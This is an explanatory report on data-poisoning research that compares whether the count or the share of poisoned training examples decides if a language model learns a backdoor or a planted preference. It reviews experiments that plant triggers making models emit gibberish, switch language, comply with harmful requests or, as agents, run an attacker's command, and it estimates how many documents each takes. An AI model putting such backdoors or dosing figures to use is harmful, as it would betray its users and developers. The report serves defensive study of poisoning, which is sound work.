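# Does the Number or the Share of Harmful Training Examples Decide What a Model Learns?

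## What count and share mean, and which experiments can tell them apart

A large language model is a program that produces text, and it learns almost all of its behaviour from examples. Its developers train it first on web pages, books and computer code, and then on sample conversations written by people or other models. Some of this material shows unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, false claims or help with crimes, and attackers may have planted some of it. Training sets run to trillions of words, too many for any developer to read, so it matters how much unwanted material a model can train on before it starts to copy it.

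In this report, a *target example* is a training example that tends to produce the unwanted behaviour, whether an attacker planted it or it occurred naturally. The *count* is the number of target examples that a model trains on. The *share* is the fraction of its training data that they make up, which some papers call the poisoning rate or the mixing ratio.

If the share decides what the model learns, large datasets offer some protection. A thousand bad documents that would harm a model trained on a million pages would have little effect on one trained on a billion. If the count decides, they would do the same damage to both models. The difference also matters for harmful text that no attacker planted. A developer who collects ten times as many web pages probably also collects roughly ten times as many bad ones, so the count rises tenfold while the share stays about the same. A model trained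 on the larger dataset would then be worse off only if the count decides.

Research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training examples, long measured those examples as a share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that earlier pretraining studies assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, 0.1% in one case, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. Their own experiments suggested that the count matters rather than the share, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, the *trigger*. Experiments on other kinds of learning have not all agreed, partly because the researchers held different things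 fixed.

### How a model trains

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a training algorithm compares each prediction with the real text. After each batch of data, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each adjustment is a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its size. An epoch is one complete pass through the dataset. An *exposure* is one instance of the model training on a given example, so a document that appears once in the dataset yields three exposures over three epochs.

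Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the full recipe for its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version for one epoch on 5.93 trillion tokens, which is roughly 1.5 million gradient steps at about 4 million tokens per batch. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. "Midtraining" has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase, which typically has more specialised data than pretraining and more data than fine-tuning. A short stage on long documents completed the base model.

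After that, training uses different kinds of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers to users' requests. In preference training, it sees pairs of answers to the same request and learns to favour the better one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones.

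These later datasets are far smaller than the pretraining data. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 2,152,112 examples in one of the Olmo team's supervised sets and 259,922 pairs in the matching preference set. A share therefore means little without knowing which stage it refers to. A thousand target examples would be about 0.4% of those preference pairs, 0.05% of the supervised examples and, at two thousand tokens each, about 0.00003% of the pretraining tokens. The number of times examples are repeated also differs by stage. *WildTrace* (2026) describes training on these same sets with two epochs over the supervised examples and one over the preference pairs.

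Larger models usually get more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that making the best use of a given amount of computing power requires doubling the training tokens whenever model size doubles. *Compute-optimal training* has come to mean about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now use far more. According to *Open-weight models*, a tracking page from the research group Epoch AI, recent models with downloadable weights had about 20 times the compute-optimal ratio by August 2025, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 comes to nearly 850 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the compute-optimal 140 billion tokens. Olmo 3 had about 42 times as many, so applying results from compute-optimal runs to a model that people actually use requires a large extrapolation.

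### Three designs

Simple arithmetic ties the two quantities together:

**count = share × dataset size**

To calculate a share, the harmful data and the total training data must be measured in the same unit, either examples or tokens. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the training data for their smallest model, which had 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens, and 0.00016% for their largest, which had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens.

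Changing any one of the three numbers changes at least one of the others, so an experimenter has to choose which one to hold fixed. In the table, *clean data* means training data that does not show the behaviour under study. *Dilution* means adding clean data while keeping the count fixed.

| Design | What changes | If the count decides | If the share decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count: add clean data | Share falls | Effect stays the same | Effect weakens |
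| Fixed share: grow everything | Count rises | Effect strengthens | Effect stays the same |
| Fixed total: swap clean examples for target examples | Count and share both rise | Effect strengthens | Effect strengthens |

Keeping the total number of training examples fixed is convenient because every model trains for the same length of time, but the count and share of harmful examples then change together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

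Suppose a fine-tuning set holds 10,000 examples. Under the count rule, a model picks up the behaviour once it trains on 250 target examples. Under the share rule, it does so once target examples reach 2.5% of the data. At this dataset size the two thresholds are the same, because 2.5% of 10,000 is 250. If an experiment keeps the total fixed and raises the number of target examples from 100 (1%) to 300 (3%), the behaviour appears under either rule, so the result can't show which rule is correct.

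Diluting the set with 300 target examples to 100,000 examples in total keeps the count at 300 but lowers the share to 0.3%. The behaviour then survives under the count rule but disappears under the share rule. The set with only 100 target examples has too few to produce the behaviour under either rule. Making the whole set ten times larger raises the count to 1,000 and leaves the share at 1%, so the behaviour should appear under the count rule and stay absent under the share rule.

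Holding the share fixed while training for longer can test whether count alone decides what a model learns. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could complete facts from invented biographies mixed into web text. In runs of 32 billion tokens, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing until the biographies passed about 30% of the data. Those runs can't separate share from count, because each biography also came up more often at higher shares: about 100 times at a share of 10%, and so about 300 times at 30%. Gu and colleagues then held the share at 20% and trained for 16 times as long. Recall stayed near zero even though each biography came up about 3,000 times, ten times as often as at a 30% share in the shorter runs. This rules out a pure count rule, at least for facts in a model this small.

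Some results also fall outside the table. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written while instructed to answer only in German. Every request contained the trigger, the name Michael, and no list contained German. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists, it answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael. Adding ordinary data had strengthened the effect, which neither rule allows. In a fixed-total version with 30,000 examples, the German rate rose with the share, peaked at 30% and fell back to zero when all the data was poisoned.

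The added lists were *contrast data*, meaning clean data with the same task and format as the target examples but without the trigger or the behaviour. When general instruction data replaced these lists, the German rate was zero. Interpreting a dilution experiment therefore requires knowing what kind of data the researchers added.

### What else changes with the data

An experiment that holds the count fixed rarely changes only the share. In compute-optimal training, the model grows along with the dataset, and larger models can learn from fewer examples. If the result stays constant across sizes, two opposite effects could be canceling out: more clean data could weaken the backdoor while a larger model learns it more easily. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the compute-optimal amount of data. This separates the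 effect of dataset size from that of model size, but only over a fourfold range of data, while the main comparison covers a more than twentyfold range.

Adding clean data also lengthens training. In the invented case, with batches of 32, one pass over 10,000 examples takes about 313 gradient steps and one pass over 100,000 takes 3,125, so any change in the outcome might come from the extra steps. Clarke and colleagues tested for this by training on the poisoned number lists alone for as many steps as their largest mixture needed, and the model still produced no German.

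The alternative is to fix the number of training steps, but this also confounds two effects. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a robotics study, explains that with steps fixed, each doubling of the data halves the passes over each example, so the effect of more data can't be separated from the effect of less training per example. In a backdoor experiment, this means that adding clean data reduces how often the model trains on each poisoned example, even though the number of poisoned examples stays the same.

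Repetition also makes counts hard to compare between studies. A model may not learn as much from seeing one document a hundred times as from seeing a hundred different documents once each. In the pretraining experiments, models saw each of the 250 documents once. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, each biography appeared hundreds or thousands of times, with its sentences reordered and reworded each time.

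Dilution also lowers the number of target examples per batch. In the invented case, a batch holds about one target example before dilution, and only one batch in ten holds any afterwards. Souly and colleagues varied this density by resuming training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoned examples making up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. The model needed more poisoned examples when the batches were denser. They suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so putting many examples into one step wastes some of them. If they are right, the number of poisoned steps matters more than the number of poisoned examples.

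Spreading poisoned examples very thinly can also weaken their effect. At the lowest shares that Clarke and colleagues tried, adding clean data reduced the German rate again once a batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average. This doesn't hold in general, since the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained saw about one poisoned document per billion tokens and still acquired the backdoor.

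Training examples can have a stronger or weaker effect when they appear later in training. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports experiments with canaries, marker strings that researchers insert into training data to test memorisation. In a small email-rewriting task, the same number of appearances left a stronger trace when they came later. In the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with a learning rate that shrank over the run, later appearances left a weaker trace. Souly and colleagues likewise found that poisoned examples at the very end of fine-tuning had little effect under a shrinking learning rate, which they attribute to the small steps at that point. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate alone raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, so a threshold count depends on the training setup as well as the behaviour.

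Differences between training stages can be even larger. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of midtraining documents about a fictional trading charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. Those 164 examples were a negligible share of all the training data about the charter. Timing is only part of the explanation, because the examples also shared the test's question-and-answer format, while the midtraining documents did not.

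### What counts as learning

Studies in this area also measure different outcomes, and there is no strong reason to expect one rule for all of them.

Backdoors are usually measured by *attack success rate*, the percentage of prompts containing the trigger that produce the behaviour. Clean data seldom contains the trigger, so little of it directly counteracts the backdoor, which makes a count rule plausible. For recalled facts, Gu and colleagues scored exact completions. They explain their thresholds by competition for a small model's limited capacity, and that competition depends on the biographies' share of the training data.

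A general disposition, such as flattery or hostility, shows itself on ordinary requests without any trigger. Every clean answer in the training data is then an example of the opposite behaviour, which suggests that the share matters more than the count. The same applies to overall quality loss, which researchers measure with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A little nonsense in a large dataset may barely affect average performance, even when it plants a working backdoor. Souly and colleagues' poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the original on such tests.

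The 250-document result concerns a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger, which researchers can measure straight after pretraining. Anthropic, which took part in the work, considers it unclear whether the pattern extends to backdoors that insert flaws into code or get around safety training. Earlier researchers had found both kinds harder to plant.

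## Pretraining experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Before the 250-document result, researchers who poisoned pretraining data chose the amount of poison as a percentage of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training tokens. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and trained the model to favor one product over another or to treat a false claim as true.

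Every model then went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data, and three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. The fourth, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because post-training had removed the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues then lowered the share of poisoned data for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps, down to 0.0001%. The backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, and at 0.01% it was about as strong as at 0.1%.

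All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was a million tokens and 0.0001% was 100,000. The result could equally be stated as a count, with the gibberish backdoor needing between 100,000 and a million poisoned tokens. Because the total was fixed, these experiments can't show whether the share or the count matters, but the two would give different thresholds on a larger dataset. On Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, a threshold of 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, while a fixed count would still be a million at most.

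### The 250-document experiments

Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead of their share. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a compute-optimal amount of data with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data. This made 24 combinations of model size, data amount and poison count, and they ran each with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

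The backdoor was again gibberish after a trigger, and the measure of success was perplexity, which describes how hard a text is to predict. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it:

**perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )**

A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from 50 equally likely options. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 text excerpts, once with the trigger added and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

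No model acquired the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250 or 500, and by the end of their training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The table compares the 250 documents, which total 420,000 tokens, with each model's training data. The last column gives the approximate number of poisoned documents each model had trained on when the backdoor appeared, as read from Anthropic's published charts.

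| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Training tokens per poisoned document | Documents seen when the backdoor appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million | 150–250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million | 100–200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million | 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion | 100–125 |

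The models did not acquire the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents but did from 250. A hundred documents of average length contain 168,000 tokens, which is 0.0014% of the smallest model's data. That share was too small for this 600-million-parameter model, yet the 13-billion-parameter model acquired the backdoor at a share about nine times smaller.

The runs with half and double the data allow the same comparison within a single model size. For the 600-million-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents in the half-size dataset (0.0028% of the data) failed to produce the backdoor, while 250 in the double-size dataset (0.00175%) succeeded. For the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.00084% failed and 0.0005% succeeded. Since the backdoor worked only at the lower share in both cases, the share of poisoned documents alone doesn't determine whether a model of a given size learns this backdoor.

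The required count may not be exactly constant. The experiment tested only three doses, which place the threshold between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and the threshold could move within that range as the dataset grows. If it rises as a power of dataset size, any exponent up to about 0.66 would fit the fourfold range of data at one model size, because 4 to the power 0.66 is about 2.5, the ratio of 250 to 100. Anthropic's charts make an exponent that high unlikely, since the backdoor appeared in the 600-million-parameter model after roughly the same number of poisoned documents at all three dataset sizes.

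Even so, the uncertainty grows quickly with extrapolation. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which has 42 times as much training data, the dose would be 250 documents if the count stayed constant, about 3,000 if it grew with the amount of data to the power 0.66, and about 10,600 if the share stayed constant.

### Whether model size hides the effect of dilution

The main comparison increased model size and dataset size together. The extra clean data could therefore have weakened the effect of the poisoned documents, while the larger models' faster learning hid that change.

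Good evidence supports the first half of this objection. In Anthropic's charts of the 250-document runs, the smallest model acquired the backdoor last, about three quarters of the way through training. Its perplexity also rose least, by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. As the table shows, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models needed fewer documents than the smallest one, even though they trained on far more clean text between poisoned documents. With 500 documents the differences mostly disappear, perhaps because 500 is well above the number any of the models needs.

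The same pattern appears in fine-tuning. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 learned a backdoor from substantially fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Souly and colleagues accept that model size may be helping the attack in their own results if clean data weakens the attack at least slightly.

The second half of the objection, that clean data weakens the backdoor, has less support. A strong dilution effect should have appeared when Souly and colleagues quadrupled the data at a fixed model size, but it did not. A fourfold increase could still be too small to reveal a weak effect that adds up over the more than twentyfold range of the main comparison. Settling the question would require training the smallest model on the largest dataset, with 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens.

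Zhang and colleagues came closest to this when they trained a 604-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about eight times the compute-optimal amount. But the lowest dose they report as about equally effective at every model size was 0.01%, or 10 million tokens. That is 24 times as many poisoned tokens as in the 250-document runs, so it provides little evidence about the threshold.

The distinction may not matter much to an attacker or a defender when developers train larger models on more data. If the larger model's efficiency offsets the dilution from the extra data, the required number of poisoned documents stays the same. But developers now often add data without adding parameters, and then there is no gain in efficiency from model size to offset the dilution.

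### How the spacing of poisoned examples affects learning

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied other factors by resuming the training of Pythia, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints and training settings. They used the version with 6.9 billion parameters and started halfway through its original run. They also used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

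The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many went into each poisoned batch and how often such batches came up. All the runs were equally long, so runs with a higher share saw more poisoned examples in total. But the researchers tracked attack success throughout training, so they could compare runs after each had seen the same number of poisoned examples. Runs with a lower share had trained on more clean data by then, but attack success was similar across shares.

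The shares vary fiftyfold, but the stretch of training is short. The paper gives its length as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. Even 300 steps are only about 630 million tokens, while the model had already trained on roughly 150 billion. The runs are therefore better evidence about the spacing of poisoned examples than about the size of the whole dataset.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether more clean training beforehand makes a model more resistant to poisoning. They took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway, and from just before the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. At the same learning rate, all three had strongly acquired the backdoor after four batches. The last checkpoint was no more resistant than the first, although it had seen about four times as much clean text (some 300 billion tokens,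 compared with 73 billion).

Four full batches contain about 4,100 examples, which is consistent with the finding that more poisoned examples are needed when they are packed densely into batches. In the mixed runs, denser batches only slightly reduced the number of training steps needed. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, but they leave this for others to test.

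The main pretraining runs can't test this hypothesis. They had at least 48 million training tokens for every poisoned document, so two of the 250 would seldom share a batch, and the number of poisoned documents was nearly the same as the number of training steps that contained one. The two numbers would differ more for common kinds of unwanted text. If one token in 100,000 belongs to such text, a batch of 4 million tokens holds about 40 of them on average. Doubling the share would then put more of the text into each batch without adding many new steps that contain it. If the hypothesis is right, doubling the share would have less effect than doubling the length of training, even though both double the total amount of unwanted text.

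### How well backdoors survive later training

Clean data has a clearer effect when it comes after the poisoned examples. Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and attack success slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged, but they had only three arrangements to compare, so they drew no conclusion about why.

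In a separate run, they gave the checkpoint near the end of training five fully poisoned batches and then let it finish its original schedule on clean data. Attack success declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. The backdoor also became more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger, but a short period of clean training removed most of those errors.

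These results suggest that the amount of clean training after the last poisoned example matters, not only the total amount. When poisoned documents are scattered through the dataset, each new one can restore what the model has begun to forget. In the 13-billion-parameter run, about a billion tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next. That is less than a third of the clean stretch in the Pythia runs, and the decline over that stretch was slow.

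Training aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. Attack success fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first had general instruction training.

Developers seldom know which behaviour to train against, so it matters more whether a backdoor survives ordinary post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this for a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

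The experiments tested two triggers: a rare string of characters and a kind of ordinary text that a user's request might contain. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. The figures below are averages over three random seeds and cover only the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

| Model size | Success with the ordinary trigger | Success with the rare trigger |
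|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the rates look high. In a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. Clean models trained in the same way never produced it. Post-training did little to weaken the backdoor. In most cases it made the backdoor show up in the test, because the pretrained models had not yet learned the test's conversation format.

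The three models had the same number and share of poisoned documents and the same amount of clean data, so only their size can explain the trend. This suggests that larger models are affected more by a given amount of poisoned data, and it is stronger evidence for that than the comparison in Anthropic's charts, although the result reflects both learning the backdoor and keeping it through post-training. It makes the objection to the 250-document result more plausible, but it can't show whether the number or the share matters, because neither varied.

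Hu and colleagues also lowered the dose for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens so that the number and share of poisoned documents fell together. With the seed they used, the attack success rate had been 20.0% at the full dose. It was 0.8% at a dose of 0.01% and 1.4% at a dose of 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents or about 500,000 tokens. The researchers attribute the higher rate at the lower dose to the noise of using one seed. The paper's summary describes attack success as "staying positive" at the lower dose, which is true, but the rate in single attempts was only 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000.

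The paper's appendix has a few runs that are closer to the design needed to answer the question. In these runs, each model trained on its own roughly compute-optimal dataset, with a fixed number of poisoned documents of about 200 tokens each. The table combines them with the 4-billion-parameter runs above, which had the same ratio of data to parameters. Each rate is for the rare trigger at the end of post-training, from one seed.

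| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

In the bottom row, the middle model's rate is far higher than the other two, which fits neither rule. The rates should be about equal or rise with model size if the count decides, and fall from left to right if the share decides. The middle model's rate is also higher than the 4.0% average for models of the same size that trained on ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. Chance may explain much of this, since results varied widely between seeds even at the full dose, from 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model. Someone would need to repeat these runs with more seeds before they could support either rule.

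The top row is easier to interpret. With 250 documents, the agent backdoor failed in every model tested, including the 4-billion-parameter one with the ordinary trigger. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because these documents were only about an eighth as long, the behaviour was more complex and the backdoor had to survive post-training. But it means their figure of 250 is for one simple backdoor, measured straight after pretraining.

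### Fixed shares and larger datasets

If the count decides, a fixed share of poisoned text should do more harm as the dataset grows. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested fixed shares on a behaviour without a trigger, a preference for one company over a competitor. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poisoned text making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

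At the highest share, 0.1%, poisoning raised this figure by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size, although the largest model had seen 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest. At 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Taken alone, the 0.1% results would suggest that the share of poisoned text determines the effect, but the most likely explanation is that the effect levels off at about 20 points and all the models had reached that limit at 0.1%.

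Multiplying each share by the amount of training data gives the number of poisoned tokens. Several pairs of runs had almost the same number, although the shares within each pair differed tenfold.

| Poisoned tokens in each pair | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.26 and 0.28 million | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709 million parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
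| About 0.60 and 0.52 million | 150 million parameters, 0.01%: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001%: +11.2 points |
| About 2.6 and 2.8 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1%: +18.6 points | 709 million parameters, 0.01%: +17.6 points |
| About 6.0 and 5.2 million | 150 million parameters, 0.1%: +20.1 points | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.01%: +18.7 points |

In three of the four pairs, cutting the share to a tenth changed the effect by less than two points. The count predicts these results much better than the share does, which is surprising for a behaviour that has no trigger. A narrow preference between two companies may be closer to a backdoor than to a general disposition such as flattery, because little of the clean data compares the two companies, so little of it counteracts the preference. However, the larger model always has the lower share, so its greater efficiency could again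 be offsetting the dilution.

After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the pattern reversed. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest share, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that their agent backdoor instead survived better in larger models. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions about companies, but doesn't affect a backdoor because its trigger never appears in those conversations.

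The clearest contrary evidence comes from research on memorisation. *Hubble* (2025) describes a set of language models built to study how they memorise training text. Its core experiment trains models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 100 and 500 billion tokens, in every combination, with the same texts inserted into both datasets. The backdoor experiments lack this full grid, which separates the effect of dataset size from that of model size over a fivefold range of data. According to the paper, the experiment "formally establishes the phenomenon of dilution", meaning that models memorise the same inserted texts less when the dataset is larger.

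A difference between memorising a passage and acquiring a backdoor may explain the result. All 250 poisoned documents contain the same simple association, so each one reinforces the others. A memorised passage depends on its own repetitions, which lie further apart in a larger dataset. Still, the finding shows that clean data can weaken what a model learns from a fixed number of examples, even at a fixed model size.

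*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines a different outcome, damage to overall quality. Halder and colleagues trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text than matched clean models did. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, and it grew faster in larger models. The shares were higher than in backdoor research. Each poisoned model had the same token budget as its clean counterpart, so count and share rose together, as in Zhang and colleagues' work. The relationship between share and damage also shifted as training went on, so the share alone doesn't determine the damage.

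None of these backdoor experiments goes beyond 13 billion parameters or about 300 billion tokens, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow. In a dataset as large as Olmo 3's, 250 poisoned documents would lie about 24 billion tokens apart, more than 20 times the widest spacing at which the backdoor took hold in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. Pythia's backdoor was already fading during 3.6 billion clean tokens, less than a sixth of that distance.

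## Fine-tuning experiments that vary clean and poisoned data separately

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes little compute, so researchers can train many copies of one model and vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data independently. Keeping the model the same also avoids the main source of doubt about the 250-document result, where the main comparison increased model size and dataset size together. In these experiments, adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones barely affects some backdoors, strengthens others, and nearly eliminates some traits that have no trigger.

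### Backdoors that clean data barely affects

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Their training sets paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions containing the trigger with compliant answers, and harmful questions lacking the trigger with refusals. They trained for one epoch in batches of 32 and repeated each setting five times. The models kept refusing harmful questions that lacked the trigger. Attack success rose with the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

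This result is harder to interpret because the researchers always included equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples. When they raised the number of poisoned examples from 20 to 100, they also raised the number of refusals from 20 to 100. The hundredfold dilution came from ordinary instructions, which have little to do with harmful requests. The experiments therefore don't show how well the poisoned examples would have worked with fewer refusals or with many more. But the poisoned share of the harmful requests can't be the only thing that matters, because it was 50% in every run while attack success ranged from low to high.

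A second set of runs avoids the problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after the trigger. The clean examples were all English questions with English answers, so they all served as contrast data. Attack success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. If the share had decided the outcome, the largest set would have needed 5,000 to 9,000 poisoned examples. Most of the poison amounts tested at that size had only one run, but a hundredfold gap is far too large to be due to chance.

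Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that fit their results. For the German backdoor, with *n* examples in total and *β* of them poisoned, they found:

**attack success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^β)**

Solving for *β* shows that the required number of poisoned examples grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%, or about 11% using the equivalent formula for Llama. The absolute numbers are less reliable, since the published constants put the German threshold in the smallest set at about 32 examples, below the 50 to 90 observed in the actual runs. The researchers also warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one shouldn't be extended to much larger datasets.

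*SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar test of a more complex backdoor, which makes an AI agent issue hidden calls to software tools. The test included 161 fine-tuning runs on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, which is only 24% of the data when combined with the largest clean set. These results show that a very high share can't make up for too low a count, but they are weaker evidence about heavy dilution than the GPT-3.5 runs because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

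In the Llama runs, the order of the data mattered more than its amount. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples and refusals first, the ordinary instructions that followed gradually removed the backdoor, which had almost disappeared after 100,000 of them. When the poisoned examples came last, at a constant learning rate, 100 were enough to implant the backdoor but 20 were not, although 20 at the start had left some of it in place. Fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end of a 1,000-example set than at the end of a 10,000-example set. Earlier clean training therefore made this backdoor harder to learn, whereas it had made no difference in the Pythia pretraining tests. The researchers have no good explanation for the difference between the two results.

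The content of the clean data can also matter more than the amount. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5 models that had learned the German backdoor, one from 90 poisoned examples and the other from 180, each in a set of 10,000. Thousands of English questions with English answers in those sets had not prevented the backdoor, but further training on 100 German questions with English answers brought attack success below 30%.

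### Backdoors that need clean data

Clarke and colleagues found cases where poisoned examples have almost no effect until a researcher adds clean ones. Their main experiment uses *subliminal learning*, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's output and picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the output is unrelated to that trait. This generally works only if the teacher and student start from the same base model. Here the teacher was a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German, and the student trained only on the teacher's number lists.

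As described earlier, adding 100,000 contrast lists to 5,000 poisoned ones raised the German rate from 0% to 72% on questions that mentioned Michael, while the rate for other names stayed at 0%. In a similar test, the rate for Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, rose from 0% to 98.7%.

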